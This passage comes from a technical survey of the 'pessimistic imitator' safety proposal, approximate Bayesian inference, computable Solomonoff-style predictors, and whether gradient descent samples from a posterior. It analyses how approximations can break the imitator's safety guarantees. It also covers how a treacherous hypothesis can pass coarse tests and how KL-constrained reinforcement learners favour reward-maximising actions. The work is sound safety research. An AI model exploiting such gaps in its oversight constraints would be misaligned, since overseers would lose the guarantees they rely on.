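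This guarantee is easy to obtain, but it compares the mixture only with its own members. If the best member loses d nats per action to the demonstrator, the bound after T actions is ln K + dT. In the earlier example, where the demonstrator chooses A 70% of the time, the best of the three hypotheses loses 0.08 nats per action. After 1,000 actions the bound is about 83 nats, of which ln 3 accounts for 1.1. Adding networks reduces d only if one of them is closer to the demonstrator than the current best. Poland and Hutter call the presence of the true distribution essential in general, for both mixtures and single hypotheses, though a hypothesis close enough to the truth, in a suitable sense, can replace it.

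The ln K bound also depends on the reweighting, which many ensembles skip. If the designer weights the K predictions equally at every step, the loss relative to the best member can be ln K per action. Suppose one network out of ten always gives the right action probability 1 and the other nine give it 0. The reweighted mixture loses 2.3 nats on the first action and nothing afterwards, while the equal-weight average loses 2.3 nats on every action.

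Another way to get a finite set is to start with a long list and permanently discard any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a cutoff. The argument behind Theorem 2 of the pessimistic imitator also applies here, so the chance of ever discarding the truth is at most the cutoff divided by the truth's prior weight, w(truth). With a prior weight of one in a million and a cutoff of 10<sup>−9</sup>, that is 0.1%. Such pruning adds little risk, provided the original list contained the truth. This bound doesn't apply to ten networks trained from different random starting points, because they weren't selected by posterior weight. Whether they cover the plausible hypotheses is an empirical question.

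### Variational inference

Variational inference keeps a distribution over hypotheses but restricts it to a convenient family, such as independent bell curves over a network's weights. For any weighting Q of the hypotheses,

Σ<sub>h</sub> Q(h) · (−ln P<sub>h</sub>(x)) + KL(Q ‖ prior) = −ln M(x) + KL(Q ‖ posterior).

The left side doesn't involve the posterior, so an algorithm can estimate it and adjust Q to make it small. The right side is the mixture's log loss plus the KL divergence from Q to the true posterior (the *variational gap*), so the left side can't fall below the mixture's log loss.

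After two A's in the three-hypothesis example, the mixture's loss is 1.03. If the family allows only weightings that put all the weight on one hypothesis, the best choice is the 0.9 hypothesis. Its loss is 0.21, and the divergence of that weighting from the prior is ln 3, or 1.10. The total is 1.31, which exceeds the mixture's loss by 0.28. This gap equals −ln 0.757, where 0.757 is the posterior weight of the 0.9 hypothesis.

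On a fixed set of data, the gap enters the bound once, like ln(1/c). An online imitator predicts with its current Q after every action, so errors can accumulate even if the gap is small at each step. The direction of the divergence also means that Q can omit the truth while the gap stays small. If the truth has a posterior weight of 1%, a Q that leaves it out and otherwise copies the posterior has a gap of only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The gap grows as evidence for the truth accumulates, reaching 2.3 nats once the truth's weight is 90%. Refitting Q would then bring the truth back in, as long as the family contains a Q that includes it and the optimizer finds it.

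Chérief-Abdellatif, Alquier and Khan (2019), in *A Generalization Bound for Online Variational Inference*, prove that some approximate methods preserve the guarantees that exact Bayesian inference offers even when the model is wrong or an adversary picks the data. Their generalization bounds cover a few existing online algorithms and a new one, all *tempered*, meaning that they scale down the influence of each observation. The proof requires the variational objective to be convex, so that the optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The objective for a deep network is generally not convex. Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues argue that the result should hold more widely and present experiments in support, but they do not prove it for deep networks.

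### When the approximation also chooses the data

In the cases above, the demonstrator supplied data whatever the learner did. The pessimistic imitator learns only when it asks the demonstrator, so a bad approximation can also keep it from getting the data that would correct it. The closest theory comes from *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and sees a random reward from that arm. Regret here means the reward lost by not always picking the best arm. *Thompson sampling*, a Bayesian method for these problems, draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior at each step, picks the best arm under that hypothesis, and updates on the reward.

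Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, studied Thompson sampling from an approximate posterior whose error stays below a constant ε at every step. They measure error with alpha-divergences, a family indexed by a number called the order here, since α already denotes the pessimistic imitator's threshold. Order 1 is the KL divergence from the posterior to the approximation, and order 0 is the reverse KL divergence, which variational inference usually minimises. Under standard assumptions, the regret of exact Thompson sampling grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Phan and colleagues show that with any constant error, however small, regret can grow linearly.

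The construction for positive orders uses two arms, the first of which is better. The approximation divides the posterior weight on "arm 1 is better" by e<sup>ε</sup> and moves the rest to "arm 2 is better". At order 1 its divergence from the posterior is at most ε, yet using it means picking the worse arm with probability at least 1 − e<sup>−ε</sup> at every step, which is about 1% when ε = 0.01. More data doesn't help, because the approximation distorts the posterior again at each step, even as the posterior converges to the right answer.

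For orders below 1, the learner can fail because its approximation keeps it from collecting the data that would correct its error. Suppose the prior wrongly gives 99% to "arm 2 is better", and rewards from arm 2 reveal nothing about the difference between the arms. An approximation that drops "arm 1 is better" has an order-0 divergence of −ln 0.99, the same 0.01 nats as before. The learner therefore always picks arm 2, the worse arm, and learns nothing about the difference, so the posterior stays at 99% and the divergence stays at 0.01 nats. The pessimistic imitator failed in a similar way when six identical actions left it with one wrong hypothesis and no reason to ask again.

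Forced exploration fixes this second failure. The learner picks an arm at random with a probability that shrinks toward zero but whose sum over time is infinite, such as 1/t. Phan and colleagues prove that, for orders of 0 or below, regret per step then goes to zero, even if ε is large. As evidence accumulates, the posterior weight on the worse arm goes to zero, so the divergence of an approximation that kept favouring that arm would eventually exceed any fixed ε. Forced exploration does not fix the problem for positive orders.

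They also ran 1,000 repetitions of each simulation. In a problem with 50 arms and 3,000 steps, forced exploration lowered the regret of both a variational method and an ensemble of five models. Swapping parts of the algorithms showed that the approximations had failed mostly by collecting the wrong data. Regret fell sharply when exact sampling gathered the data and the approximation only picked the arms, but it was about as high as with the approximation alone when these roles were reversed.

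An imitator could apply the same remedy by querying the demonstrator at random with probability 1/t at step t, or about 14 times in the first million steps. This is only an analogy, because Phan and colleagues did not study imitators. Random queries also can't fix an approximation that cannot represent the truth.

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, study bandits where each arm has a list of features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. They show that regret still grows as the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithms, if two divergences between the approximation and the posterior stay below some finite ε at every step. This ε doesn't have to be small. One divergence has an order above 1 and grows when the approximation gives too little weight to values that are likely under the posterior.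 The other has an order below 0 and grows when the approximation gives too much weight to values that are very unlikely under the posterior. When only one of the two is bounded, they construct cases where regret is proportional to the number of steps.

Approximating the posterior loosens the bound by increasing its constants. For Gaussian posteriors, an order of 2 and ε = 1, a factor that multiplies most of the bound rises from about 6 to about 119. Approximation did much less harm in the simulations, where the approximate and exact versions had similar regret with ten arms, up to 20 features and up to 1,000 steps.

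Both papers describe their negative results as worst cases, not as predictions that approximate methods will fail. Their positive results are hard to use because the conditions refer to the divergence from the exact posterior at every step, and a designer who uses an approximation usually can't compute that posterior.

### Why the pessimistic imitator is more fragile

The safety of the pessimistic imitator depends on it never assigning any action, in any situation, a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Taking the minimum over the top set ensures this as long as the set contains the true model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use the same inequality to show that a reinforcement learner kept within a KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. They add that no other imitator that asks for help has been shown to satisfy the inequality with high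 probability.

An approximation can be very accurate on average and still violate the inequality badly. Suppose the demonstrator takes some disastrous action with probability 10<sup>−9</sup>, and the approximation is within 0.001 of the demonstrator in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The approximation may then give the disaster a probability of 0.001, and an imitator that acts on it would cause the disaster about once in a thousand actions instead of once in a billion.

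KL divergence can stay small even when the imitator is far more likely than the demonstrator to take a rare action. If the demonstrator takes an action with probability 10<sup>−9</sup> and the imitator takes it with probability 0.001, the divergence from demonstrator to imitator is 0.001 nats per action. Even in the safer direction, from imitator to demonstrator, it is only 0.013. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda remark that a rise in an event's probability from 10<sup>−9</sup> to 1% should concern us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%, but the total variation is almost exactly the same for both.

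Accuracy at each stage also doesn't guarantee accuracy overall. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out that two policies can each have an arbitrarily small KL divergence to a third while the divergence from one to the other is infinite. For example, suppose the demonstrator never chooses B, while the ideal mixture and its approximation both choose B 0.5% of the time. The demonstrator's divergence to the mixture is 0.005 and the approximation's is zero, but the approximation's divergence to the demonstrator is infinite.

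The error may also fall where it does the most harm. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that if a designer lets a reinforcement learner depart from a trusted policy by a fixed amount of total variation, then even with a perfect copy of that policy, the only actions whose probability rises are those that maximise expected reward. When the reward is flawed, these can be the actions that the constraint was supposed to prevent.

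Some parts of the pessimistic imitator tolerate approximation better than others. Errors in the posterior weights are manageable if the designer can limit them. If every weight is right to within a factor of 2, lowering the threshold from α to α/4 keeps the true model in the top set whenever its exact weight is above α, but the imitator makes more queries.

A missing hypothesis is worse, because removing a hypothesis from the set can raise the minimum but never lower it. After two A's, the three-hypothesis imitator plays A with probability 0.5 and asks with probability 0.4. If the approximation omits the 0.5 hypothesis, the imitator plays A with probability 0.9 and never asks. The same omission raises the plain mixture's prediction only from 0.80 to 0.89.

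Errors in the hypotheses' own probabilities would also break the inequality. If a designer knew that no probability was too high by more than 0.001, subtracting 0.001 from each one (stopping at zero) would restore the inequality. The subtracted probability would go to queries. The travel agent has 17 actions, so it could end up asking on up to 1.7% of steps forever, whereas under Theorem 1 the probability of asking goes to zero. The imitator could also never choose an action it gave a probability below 0.001, which for a language model would exclude most of the vocabulary at nearly every step.

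The subtraction works only if the limit of 0.001 holds in every situation, because an approximation with an average error of 0.001 could be completely wrong in one situation out of a thousand.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say it is an open question how to approximate the pessimistic imitator tractably. They think replacing the top set with an ensemble may be a step in the right direction. But where catastrophic outcomes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant modes of the posterior (its separate clusters of plausible hypotheses).

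## Which versions of universal prediction can actually be computed?

Solomonoff's predictor satisfies realizability for any computable demonstrator, but no computer can run it. Several researchers have made computable versions of it by limiting the hypotheses, the running time or both. Each version keeps a different part of the original bound.

### Why Solomonoff's predictor has no algorithm

To estimate Solomonoff's weighted sum from below, a computer runs every program of up to L bits for s steps and adds the weights of those that print the sequence. Some of the remaining programs would eventually print it and others are stuck in loops, but the computer can't always tell which. The error is at most the total weight of these undecided programs, but that weight never shrinks to zero.

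Predictions are less stable than the estimates because a prediction is a ratio of two of them. Suppose the estimates are 0.0010 for the history followed by A and 0.0005 for the history followed by B, so A has probability 0.67. If a 9-bit program then finally prints the history followed by B, it adds 2<sup>−9</sup>, or about 0.002, to the second estimate. The probability of A falls to 0.29, and there was no way to predict this drop from the earlier calculation.

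*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a short proof that every computable predictor, however sophisticated, fails completely on some computable sequence. The proof builds a binary sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the one the predictor outputs given the symbols before it. The predictor is wrong every time, and the sequence is computable because the predictor is. If the predictor outputs probabilities, each symbol in the sequence is the one it assigns the lower probability.

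We can construct a sequence that the three-hypothesis mixture predicts badly by always choosing the action to which it assigns the lower probability, with ties going to B. Before any data, the mixture assigns A and B probability 0.50 each, so the first action is B. It then assigns A only 0.29, so the next action is A. The counts are now equal and the probabilities return to 0.50, so the sequence continues B, A, B, A forever. The mixture loses at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on every action, although a tiny program generates the sequence and Solomonoff's predictor would soon learn it.

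A human demonstrator would produce such a sequence only by working out the imitator's predictions and contradicting them. So the proof doesn't show that computable imitators must fail on people, but it does show that any computable list of hypotheses leaves some out.

### Powerful predictors are complex or slow

Legg also shows that no simple program can learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity. Here "learn" means making no more errors after some finite point, and a sequence has complexity n if its shortest program is n bits long. For any predictor, a program that runs the predictor and inverts its output generates a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. That program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must be at least about n bits long.

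Predictors of roughly that length exist. One of them stores a single number, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs all the programs in parallel until that many have printed enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol from the first one whose output matches the history. The stored number takes about n bits, and no algorithm can compute it for every n, so someone would have to supply it. Legg also proves that, beyond some complexity, no fixed formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that level. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

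The sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute, so this result matters less for imitation than it may seem. One short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can print within 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and people presumably choose their actions well within that limit. But to predict the symbol after the nth, this predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps each, which comes to about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps by the hundredth symbol.

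The inverting argument applies to time as well as length. Inverting a prediction takes almost no time, so a predictor that covers every sequence computable within some time limit must itself exceed that limit, or come very close to it.

### Programs with a time limit

The pessimistic imitator can run on a restricted list of this kind. Cohen and colleagues suggest using all programs that compute a policy in time proportional to the length of the history, weighted by Solomonoff's length-based prior. This makes the imitator computable, and all five theorems hold if the demonstrator's policy is on the list. The paper doesn't give a running time.

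A direct implementation would be infeasible, because it would have to consider about 10<sup>301</sup> programs just to include a 1,000-bit demonstrator. The list would also have to grow. A program can be left out only if its prior weight is too small for it to reach the top set, and that cutoff depends on how well the leading hypothesis has explained the data. If the demonstrator chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, even the correct hypothesis loses half of its unnormalised weight with each action, so the cutoff also halves.

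*Speed priors* penalise slow programs gradually. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first in 2002. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) introduced a variant and proved the first general loss bounds. In this variant, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print the sequence contributes 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>/t, so doubling the running time halves the contribution, just as adding one bit does.

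Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints a deterministic demonstrator's first n actions in n² steps. The variant gives those actions a probability of at least 2<sup>−1000</sup>/n², so its total log loss is at most 693 + 2 ln n nats. After a million actions that is 721, compared with Solomonoff's permanent limit of 693. Filan and colleagues prove the same logarithmic growth for random demonstrators, provided a polynomial-time program can compute each sequence's probability to within a constant factor. (Polynomial time means time bounded by a fixed power of the sequence's length.)

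Schmidhuber's original prior has the weaker guarantee. Up to a constant factor, it is equivalent to a sum in which a program of length ℓ and running time t contributes 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>/t, so every bit counts twice. Here a program's input also includes the random bits that determine the demonstrator's choices, so those count twice too. For a demonstrator who flips fair coins, the proof method allows an extra loss of 0.69 nats on every action, so it gives no useful guarantee. The logarithmic bound holds for deterministic sequences, and the random case was still open when Filan and colleagues wrote their paper.

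Both take prohibitively long to compute. In the worst case, the known algorithm for Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the sequence, and the one for the variant takes doubly exponential time. Filan and colleagues use the inverting argument to prove that neither can be computed in polynomial time in general, but Schmidhuber's prior can be on sequences that are themselves computable in polynomial time, which they count as encouraging. However, the proof's estimate of the running time contains a factor of 2<sup>2ℓ</sup> for a program of ℓ bits, which is about 10<sup>602</sup> for the 1,000-bit demonstrator.

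They compare speed priors with a mixture that Vladimir Vovk introduced in 1989, which does run in polynomial time. The designer fixes a time limit in advance and restricts how many bits of its program a hypothesis may read, with a limit that grows only logarithmically with the length of the history. This keeps the computation small because there are only polynomially many program beginnings to track. But if the limit is log<sub>2</sub> n bits for a history of n actions, a hypothesis could not finish reading a 1,000-bit program until the history contained 2<sup>1000</sup> actions.

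### Context tree weighting

Restricting the form of the hypotheses works much better. *Context tree weighting*, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, computes an exact Bayes mixture over a very large class with very little computation. Each hypothesis is a tree that assigns the next action a probability based on the most recent actions, up to a maximum depth D. For example, a tree with three leaves can use one probability if the last action was A, a second if the last two actions were A then B, and a third if they were both B.

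In *Context Tree Switching*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) count 5 possible tree shapes at depth 2, 677 at depth 4 and 458,330 at depth 5. The mixture averages over all shapes and, within each shape, over every value of the probabilities at the leaves. The second average has a simple formula. If a leaf has recorded *a* A's and *b* B's, it gives A the probability (*a* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is 0.83 after two A's and no B's.

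The algorithm avoids listing the tree shapes by working on one node at a time. Each node stands for a context, such as "the last action was B". It is either a leaf, with a single probability covering all the actions that followed the context, or it splits into two longer contexts. The algorithm computes the probability of the data under each option and averages the two equally. For a split, that probability is the product of the two children's averages. Expanding the product gives one term for every pair of subtrees, so a single multiplication sums over all the pairs. Each new action requires updating D + 1 nodes, or six at depth 5.

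The prior weight of a shape is 2 to the power of minus its description length. With a maximum depth of 2, the three-leaf tree takes 3 bits to describe and has a weight of 1/8. The regret after n actions, in bits, is then less than

3 + 3 × (½ log<sub>2</sub>(n/3) + 1).

The first 3 accounts for learning the shape, and the rest accounts for learning the three probabilities. For n = 1,000 the total is 18.6 bits, or 12.9 nats. For a million actions it is 33.5 bits, or 23.2 nats. The total keeps growing because a leaf's probability can be any number between 0 and 1 and no single value has positive prior weight, but it grows very slowly. The bound also holds for every sequence, even when the predictor is compared with the three probabilities that fit that sequence best.

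*Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) gives the exact result for alphabets of any size, so actions need not be binary. Veness and colleagues extend the class differently, with a mixture that can switch between models partway through a sequence. The models can be of any kind, including trained networks. If the best of ten networks changes three times in a million actions, the switching mixture loses at most 93 bits (64 nats) more than a predictor that knew in advance which network to use when. The computation per action is proportional to the number of models. As with the fixed mixture of K networks, the bound compares the mixture only with its own members.

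### Gated linear networks

A neural network can also have online guarantees if it is designed for them. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) describes networks in which every neuron predicts the final target directly. Each neuron converts its input probabilities into log odds, takes a weighted sum and converts the result back into a probability. It has several sets of weights, and in a step called *gating*, some feature of the current input determines which set it uses.

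The log loss of a single neuron is a convex function of its weights, unlike the loss of an ordinary deep network. Standard results therefore show that the neuron's regret against the best fixed weights in hindsight grows at most as √T over T steps with a simple gradient update, or as log T with an update that needs more computation.

This way of combining probabilities also partly resembles pessimism, because each input has what Veness and colleagues call a "right of veto". If three inputs give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 10<sup>−9</sup>, and each has weight 1/3, their plain average is 0.33 but the neuron's output is 0.001. The pessimistic imitator would use the minimum, 10<sup>−9</sup>, so the veto is far too weak to give the inequality that the imitator's safety proof needs.

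The regret bound covers one neuron and the inputs it receives, so it doesn't compare the whole network with the demonstrator. For the whole network, Veness and colleagues report a capacity theorem, under which a network with suitable gating and enough neurons will learn any continuous density function to any accuracy. This is stronger than the usual proof that suitable weights exist, because it also covers the learning procedure. But it applies to sufficiently large networks, so it doesn't establish how accurate a particular network will be.

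### Training a network on random programs

Solomonoff's distribution is impossible to calculate but easy to sample from. The output of a universal machine fed random bits follows the distribution exactly. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss on such sequences would be Solomonoff's. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to train ordinary neural networks.

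Grau-Moya and colleagues' convergence argument has two parts. The first is a theorem that the frequencies in the data converge to Solomonoff's probabilities as the number of samples grows, provided the limits on program length, running time and output length grow as well. The second concludes that the network converges to the same probabilities, assuming that it can represent the distribution and that training finds the right weights. They call these assumptions unrealistic and say that the conclusion follows tautologically from them.

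They also prove that the random programs needn't be sampled uniformly. A designer can favour more interesting programs without losing universality if the sampling distribution is computable, gives every finite beginning of a program a positive probability, and lets that probability go to zero as the beginning gets longer. Under uniform sampling, only about one program in 5,000 produced output without a regular pattern. A better sampling distribution raised this yield 137-fold, but the reported results come from networks trained before this improvement.

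The experiments used five architectures in three sizes. The largest transformer had six layers, which is very small for a language model. Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, each 256 symbols long, and the programs ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells.

The clearest test used sequences from random context trees up to 24 levels deep, because context tree weighting gives the exact Bayes mixture for comparison. Larger networks had lower regret, and the largest transformer and the largest LSTM (a recurrent network with a memory) matched context tree weighting on 6,000 test sequences. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, and the LSTMs did best.

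On the random-program data, larger networks again did better, and all of them had lower loss than an upper bound on Solomonoff's loss. This is only weak evidence that the networks are close to the ideal, because the bound comes from the length of the program that generated the sequence, and Grau-Moya and colleagues describe it as loose. Transfer to other data was modest. Transformers trained on random programs gained a little accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings, and the LSTMs transferred best to the context-tree data.

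Even the match with context tree weighting holds only on average, which is much weaker than dominance. Suppose a network's regret against the true source, averaged over sources drawn from the prior, is 10 nats. Expected regret is never negative, so a source with prior weight w can have an expected regret of at most 10/w. For w = 1/1,000 that bound is 10,000 nats, whereas a Bayes mixture's regret would be at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. A test on 6,000 sequences will usually contain none from a given source much rarer than one in 6,000.

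### Are transformers already approximating Solomonoff?

*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) proposes that transformers approximate Solomonoff's predictor without special training data. Its other main hypotheses, of seven in total, are that transformers do this better than other sequence predictors and that gradient descent performs a similar induction during training. The fallback versions replace the class of all programs with programs that run on simpler machines or with limited memory.

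The paper reports no experiments of its own, so all seven are conjectures, and the evidence for and against them comes from other people's results. As support, Young and Witbrock cite proofs that transformers can emulate any Turing machine, and evidence that large untrained networks contain small subnetworks that train well by themselves. They infer that a random network probably contains something close to every program, and that training gives more weight to the useful ones. This goes well beyond the evidence, because finding a subnetwork that trains well on one task doesn't show that the network contains arbitrary programs. They also suggest that averaging the weights of several networks might produce a mixture of their programs, but in general a network with averaged weights doesn't compute the average of the original networks' predictions.

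The experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues comes closest to testing the second hypothesis, and its result was mixed. Transformers were often the best architecture up to the training length and often the worst beyond it. Young and Witbrock point out that the poor results beyond that length could be due to the particular transformer used, whose method of encoding positions gave it no training on positions after 256. They also cite work in which transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and worse on tasks that need more. This fits the fallback hypotheses better than the original ones. Whether gradient descent on ordinary data produces a mixture is a separate question.

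### Which class could contain a person?

| Method | Hypotheses covered | Computation | Bound on extra log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solomonoff's predictor | All computable | Impossible | Constant |
| Pessimistic imitator on linear-time programs | Linear-time policies | Finite, no estimate given | Its five theorems |
| Speed prior, 2016 variant | Estimable in polynomial time | Doubly exponential | Grows as log n |
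| Schmidhuber's speed prior | Deterministic, polynomial time | Exponential in general | Grows as log n |
| Context tree weighting | Trees up to depth D | D + 1 updates per action | About ½ log<sub>2</sub> n bits per leaf |
| Gated linear network | Fixed weights for each neuron | One pass through the data | Grows as √T or log T, per neuron |
| Network trained on random programs | Unknown | One network evaluation per prediction | None |

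Among the classes whose mixture takes a finite amount of computation, the linear-time class is the most likely to contain a human demonstrator. A person does a roughly fixed amount of thinking per second, so a good simulation of one might well fit the time limit, although Cohen and colleagues expect some mismatch between any program and a real demonstrator. But nobody can run the mixture over that class in practice.

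Context trees have the opposite problem. Consider a demonstrator who usually repeats what they did twenty actions earlier, and does the opposite one time in ten. A one-line program describes this habit, but a tree can't skip the nineteen more recent actions. It needs a separate leaf for each of the 2<sup>20</sup> possible recent histories, and the regret bound exceeds two million bits. What a person writes in a long document depends on names, promises and arguments from thousands of words back, so no tree of feasible size models them well. The bound still holds for such a person, but it compares the imitator with a tree that is a bad model of them. For now, the only exact mixture discussed here that takes little compute to run covers hypotheses too simple to include a human demonstrator.

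## Does gradient descent produce anything like a Bayes mixture?

People who call neural networks approximately Bayesian may mean that training resembles a draw from a posterior, so that gradient descent, started from random weights, ends at each possible network about as often as that network's posterior probability would suggest. They may instead mean that a trained network averages over hypotheses as it reads its input, shifting its predictions as evidence accumulates in the text. Neither claim implies the other, because a network drawn from a posterior need not average over hypotheses, and a network that averages well could come from training that does not resemble such a draw.

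### Training as a draw from a posterior

To make the claim about training precise, we can treat each setting of a network's weights as a hypothesis and the distribution of random starting weights as the prior. Many settings compute the same function, so a function's prior probability is the chance that a randomly initialised network computes it. If the training labels contain no noise, Bayes' rule assigns zero probability to every function that gets a label wrong and rescales the probabilities of the rest. We could in principle sample from this posterior by repeatedly initialising networks at random and keeping only those that fit the data perfectly.

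Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared this posterior with trained networks. They trained a small network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even from odd, starting from a million random initializations and stopping each run as soon as it made no training errors. They counted networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 10<sup>30</sup> different functions. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a model that matches random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

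The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both the training runs and the posterior draws, and a function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other architectures, on pictures of clothing and on film reviews. They conclude that networks generalise mainly because their architecture makes simple functions common before training starts, and that gradient descent adds only second-order differences.

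This comparison is too coarse for a safety argument. About 23,000 of the million training runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior draws, and sampling can't measure probabilities much below one in a million. The comparison also treats two networks as the same function if they give the same labels to the 100 test images, regardless of how confident they are or what they do on other inputs. A treacherous hypothesis that labeled those images correctly would count as the same function as the correct hypothesis.

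Theoretical work supports a weaker form of the claim. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how gradient descent with a constant step size first approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. Tuning the training settings can make the spread of this movement approximate a posterior near that optimum. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that over long runs the distribution near such a point is effectively a tempered posterior (sharper or flatter than the exact one), corrected for which regions of weight space training can reach. They support this with experiments on several models.

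*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that training real networks probably does not sample from the exact posterior. A variant of gradient descent that adds carefully scaled noise does so in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. Ordinary gradient descent has the same problem and also gets the probabilities wrong on small scales. The paper takes the more modest position that training picks among low-loss weights in a reasonably fair way, while the architecture makes simple functions abundant.

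### One draw is not an average

If the strong claim were true, a developer who trained one network and froze it would have a single draw from the posterior. In the three-hypothesis example, after two A's, that draw has a 76% chance of being the 0.9 hypothesis. If it is, and the demonstrator follows the 0.5 hypothesis, the network's expected extra loss is 0.51 nats per action, or 511 nats over 1,000 actions. The mixture's expected total extra loss would never exceed 1.10 nats, because the mixture would keep updating. As a run of B's gets longer, the ratio of the frozen network's probability for that run to the mixture's approaches zero, so no constant c satisfies the dominance inequality.

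One guarantee still holds if we average over training runs. Suppose the network acts alone after the demonstrations end. The chance that its next three actions are all B is 0.757 × 0.001 + 0.234 × 0.125 + 0.009 × 0.729, or 3.7%. The mixture would give three B's exactly the same probability if it acted alone and updated on its own actions, and the same holds for every possible future. The earlier limit of 1 − e<sup>−ε</sup> on the probability of a disaster therefore also applies to a randomly drawn network, provided the draw comes from the exact posterior. But it does not bound the probability for the particular network the developer got. The developer has a 76% chance of getting a network that produces three B's with probability 0.1%, and a 1% chance of getting one that does so with probability 73%. If the developer deploys many copies, they all share the same error.

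Approximate sampling weakens the guarantee further. If gradient descent finds every function at most C times as often as posterior sampling would, then any event is at most C times as likely as it is under the mixture. With ε = 0.01 and C = 10, the upper bound on the probability of a disaster rises from 1% to 10%. Mingard and colleagues' results are consistent with a ratio of about ten for common functions, but they do not bound the ratio for rare ones.

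Measuring how much a single network differs from the average in practice requires computing the average. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that moves through weight space by simulating a sliding particle and whose samples converge to the exact posterior if it runs long enough. For a 20-layer network that classifies small photographs, they collected 720 samples, each requiring about 70,000 gradient computations over the whole dataset. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data.

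The average of these samples had higher accuracy and lower log loss than a single trained network, and it also beat an ensemble of 50 trained networks. So ordinary training doesn't produce the average. On some test images, the probability of the correct label ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across samples. A sample that gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 has a log loss of 6.9 nats on that image, but an average in which half the samples give it nearly 1 has a log loss of about 0.7.

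Averaging did not always help. When Izmailov and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted the test images, the posterior average did worse than every method they tried that needed less computation, and under heavy corruption it also did worse than a single trained network. The mixture's bounds don't apply here, because the corrupted images come from a different source than the data used to compute the posterior.

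### Why do sharpened posteriors predict better?

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had earlier reported that the exact posterior performed badly even on ordinary test data. They sampled from posteriors at different *temperatures*. A posterior at temperature 1/10 is the ordinary posterior raised to the tenth power, which is equivalent to counting every observation ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power too. In the three-hypothesis example, this would raise the weight of the 0.9 hypothesis after two A's from 0.76 to 0.99999, and the predicted probability of A from 0.80 to 0.90.

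On image classification, Wenzel and colleagues got much better predictions at temperatures below 1/10 than at temperature 1, which gives the ordinary posterior. At temperature 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single trained network. On film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. This is surprising because no predictor can beat the ordinary posterior on average if the model and prior are correct. When they generated artificial data from the model's own prior, temperature 1 was the best, so the problem seemed to lie in the prior, the model of the data or the sampling method.

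Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect to *data augmentation*, training on randomly altered copies of each image. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off in the code that Wenzel and colleagues had used. Their own sampler did best at temperature 1 on the film reviews, but lower temperatures improved their results on corrupted images. The review *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also notes that augmentation doesn't account for the whole effect in some models. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that a wrong prior or model produces the effect only when the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it fits even the training data too loosely.

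Work from 2025 and 2026 points to more than one reason why cooling the posterior can help. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports a clear correlation between lower temperature and better performance in reinforcement learning on small video games. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) studies variational inference with independent weights. In its Gaussian examples, cooling the approximate posterior by the right amount recovers the exact posterior's predictions. Cooling helps in these examples because it corrects the approximation, so the improvement is not evidence against the exact posterior.

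Cooling also weakens the guarantees. As the temperature falls to zero, the average reduces to the single best hypothesis, and the predictor becomes the static learner of Poland and Hutter, which has a much weaker bound than the mixture. A network that predicts well may therefore be closer to that learner than to the mixture.

### Averaging inside a single network

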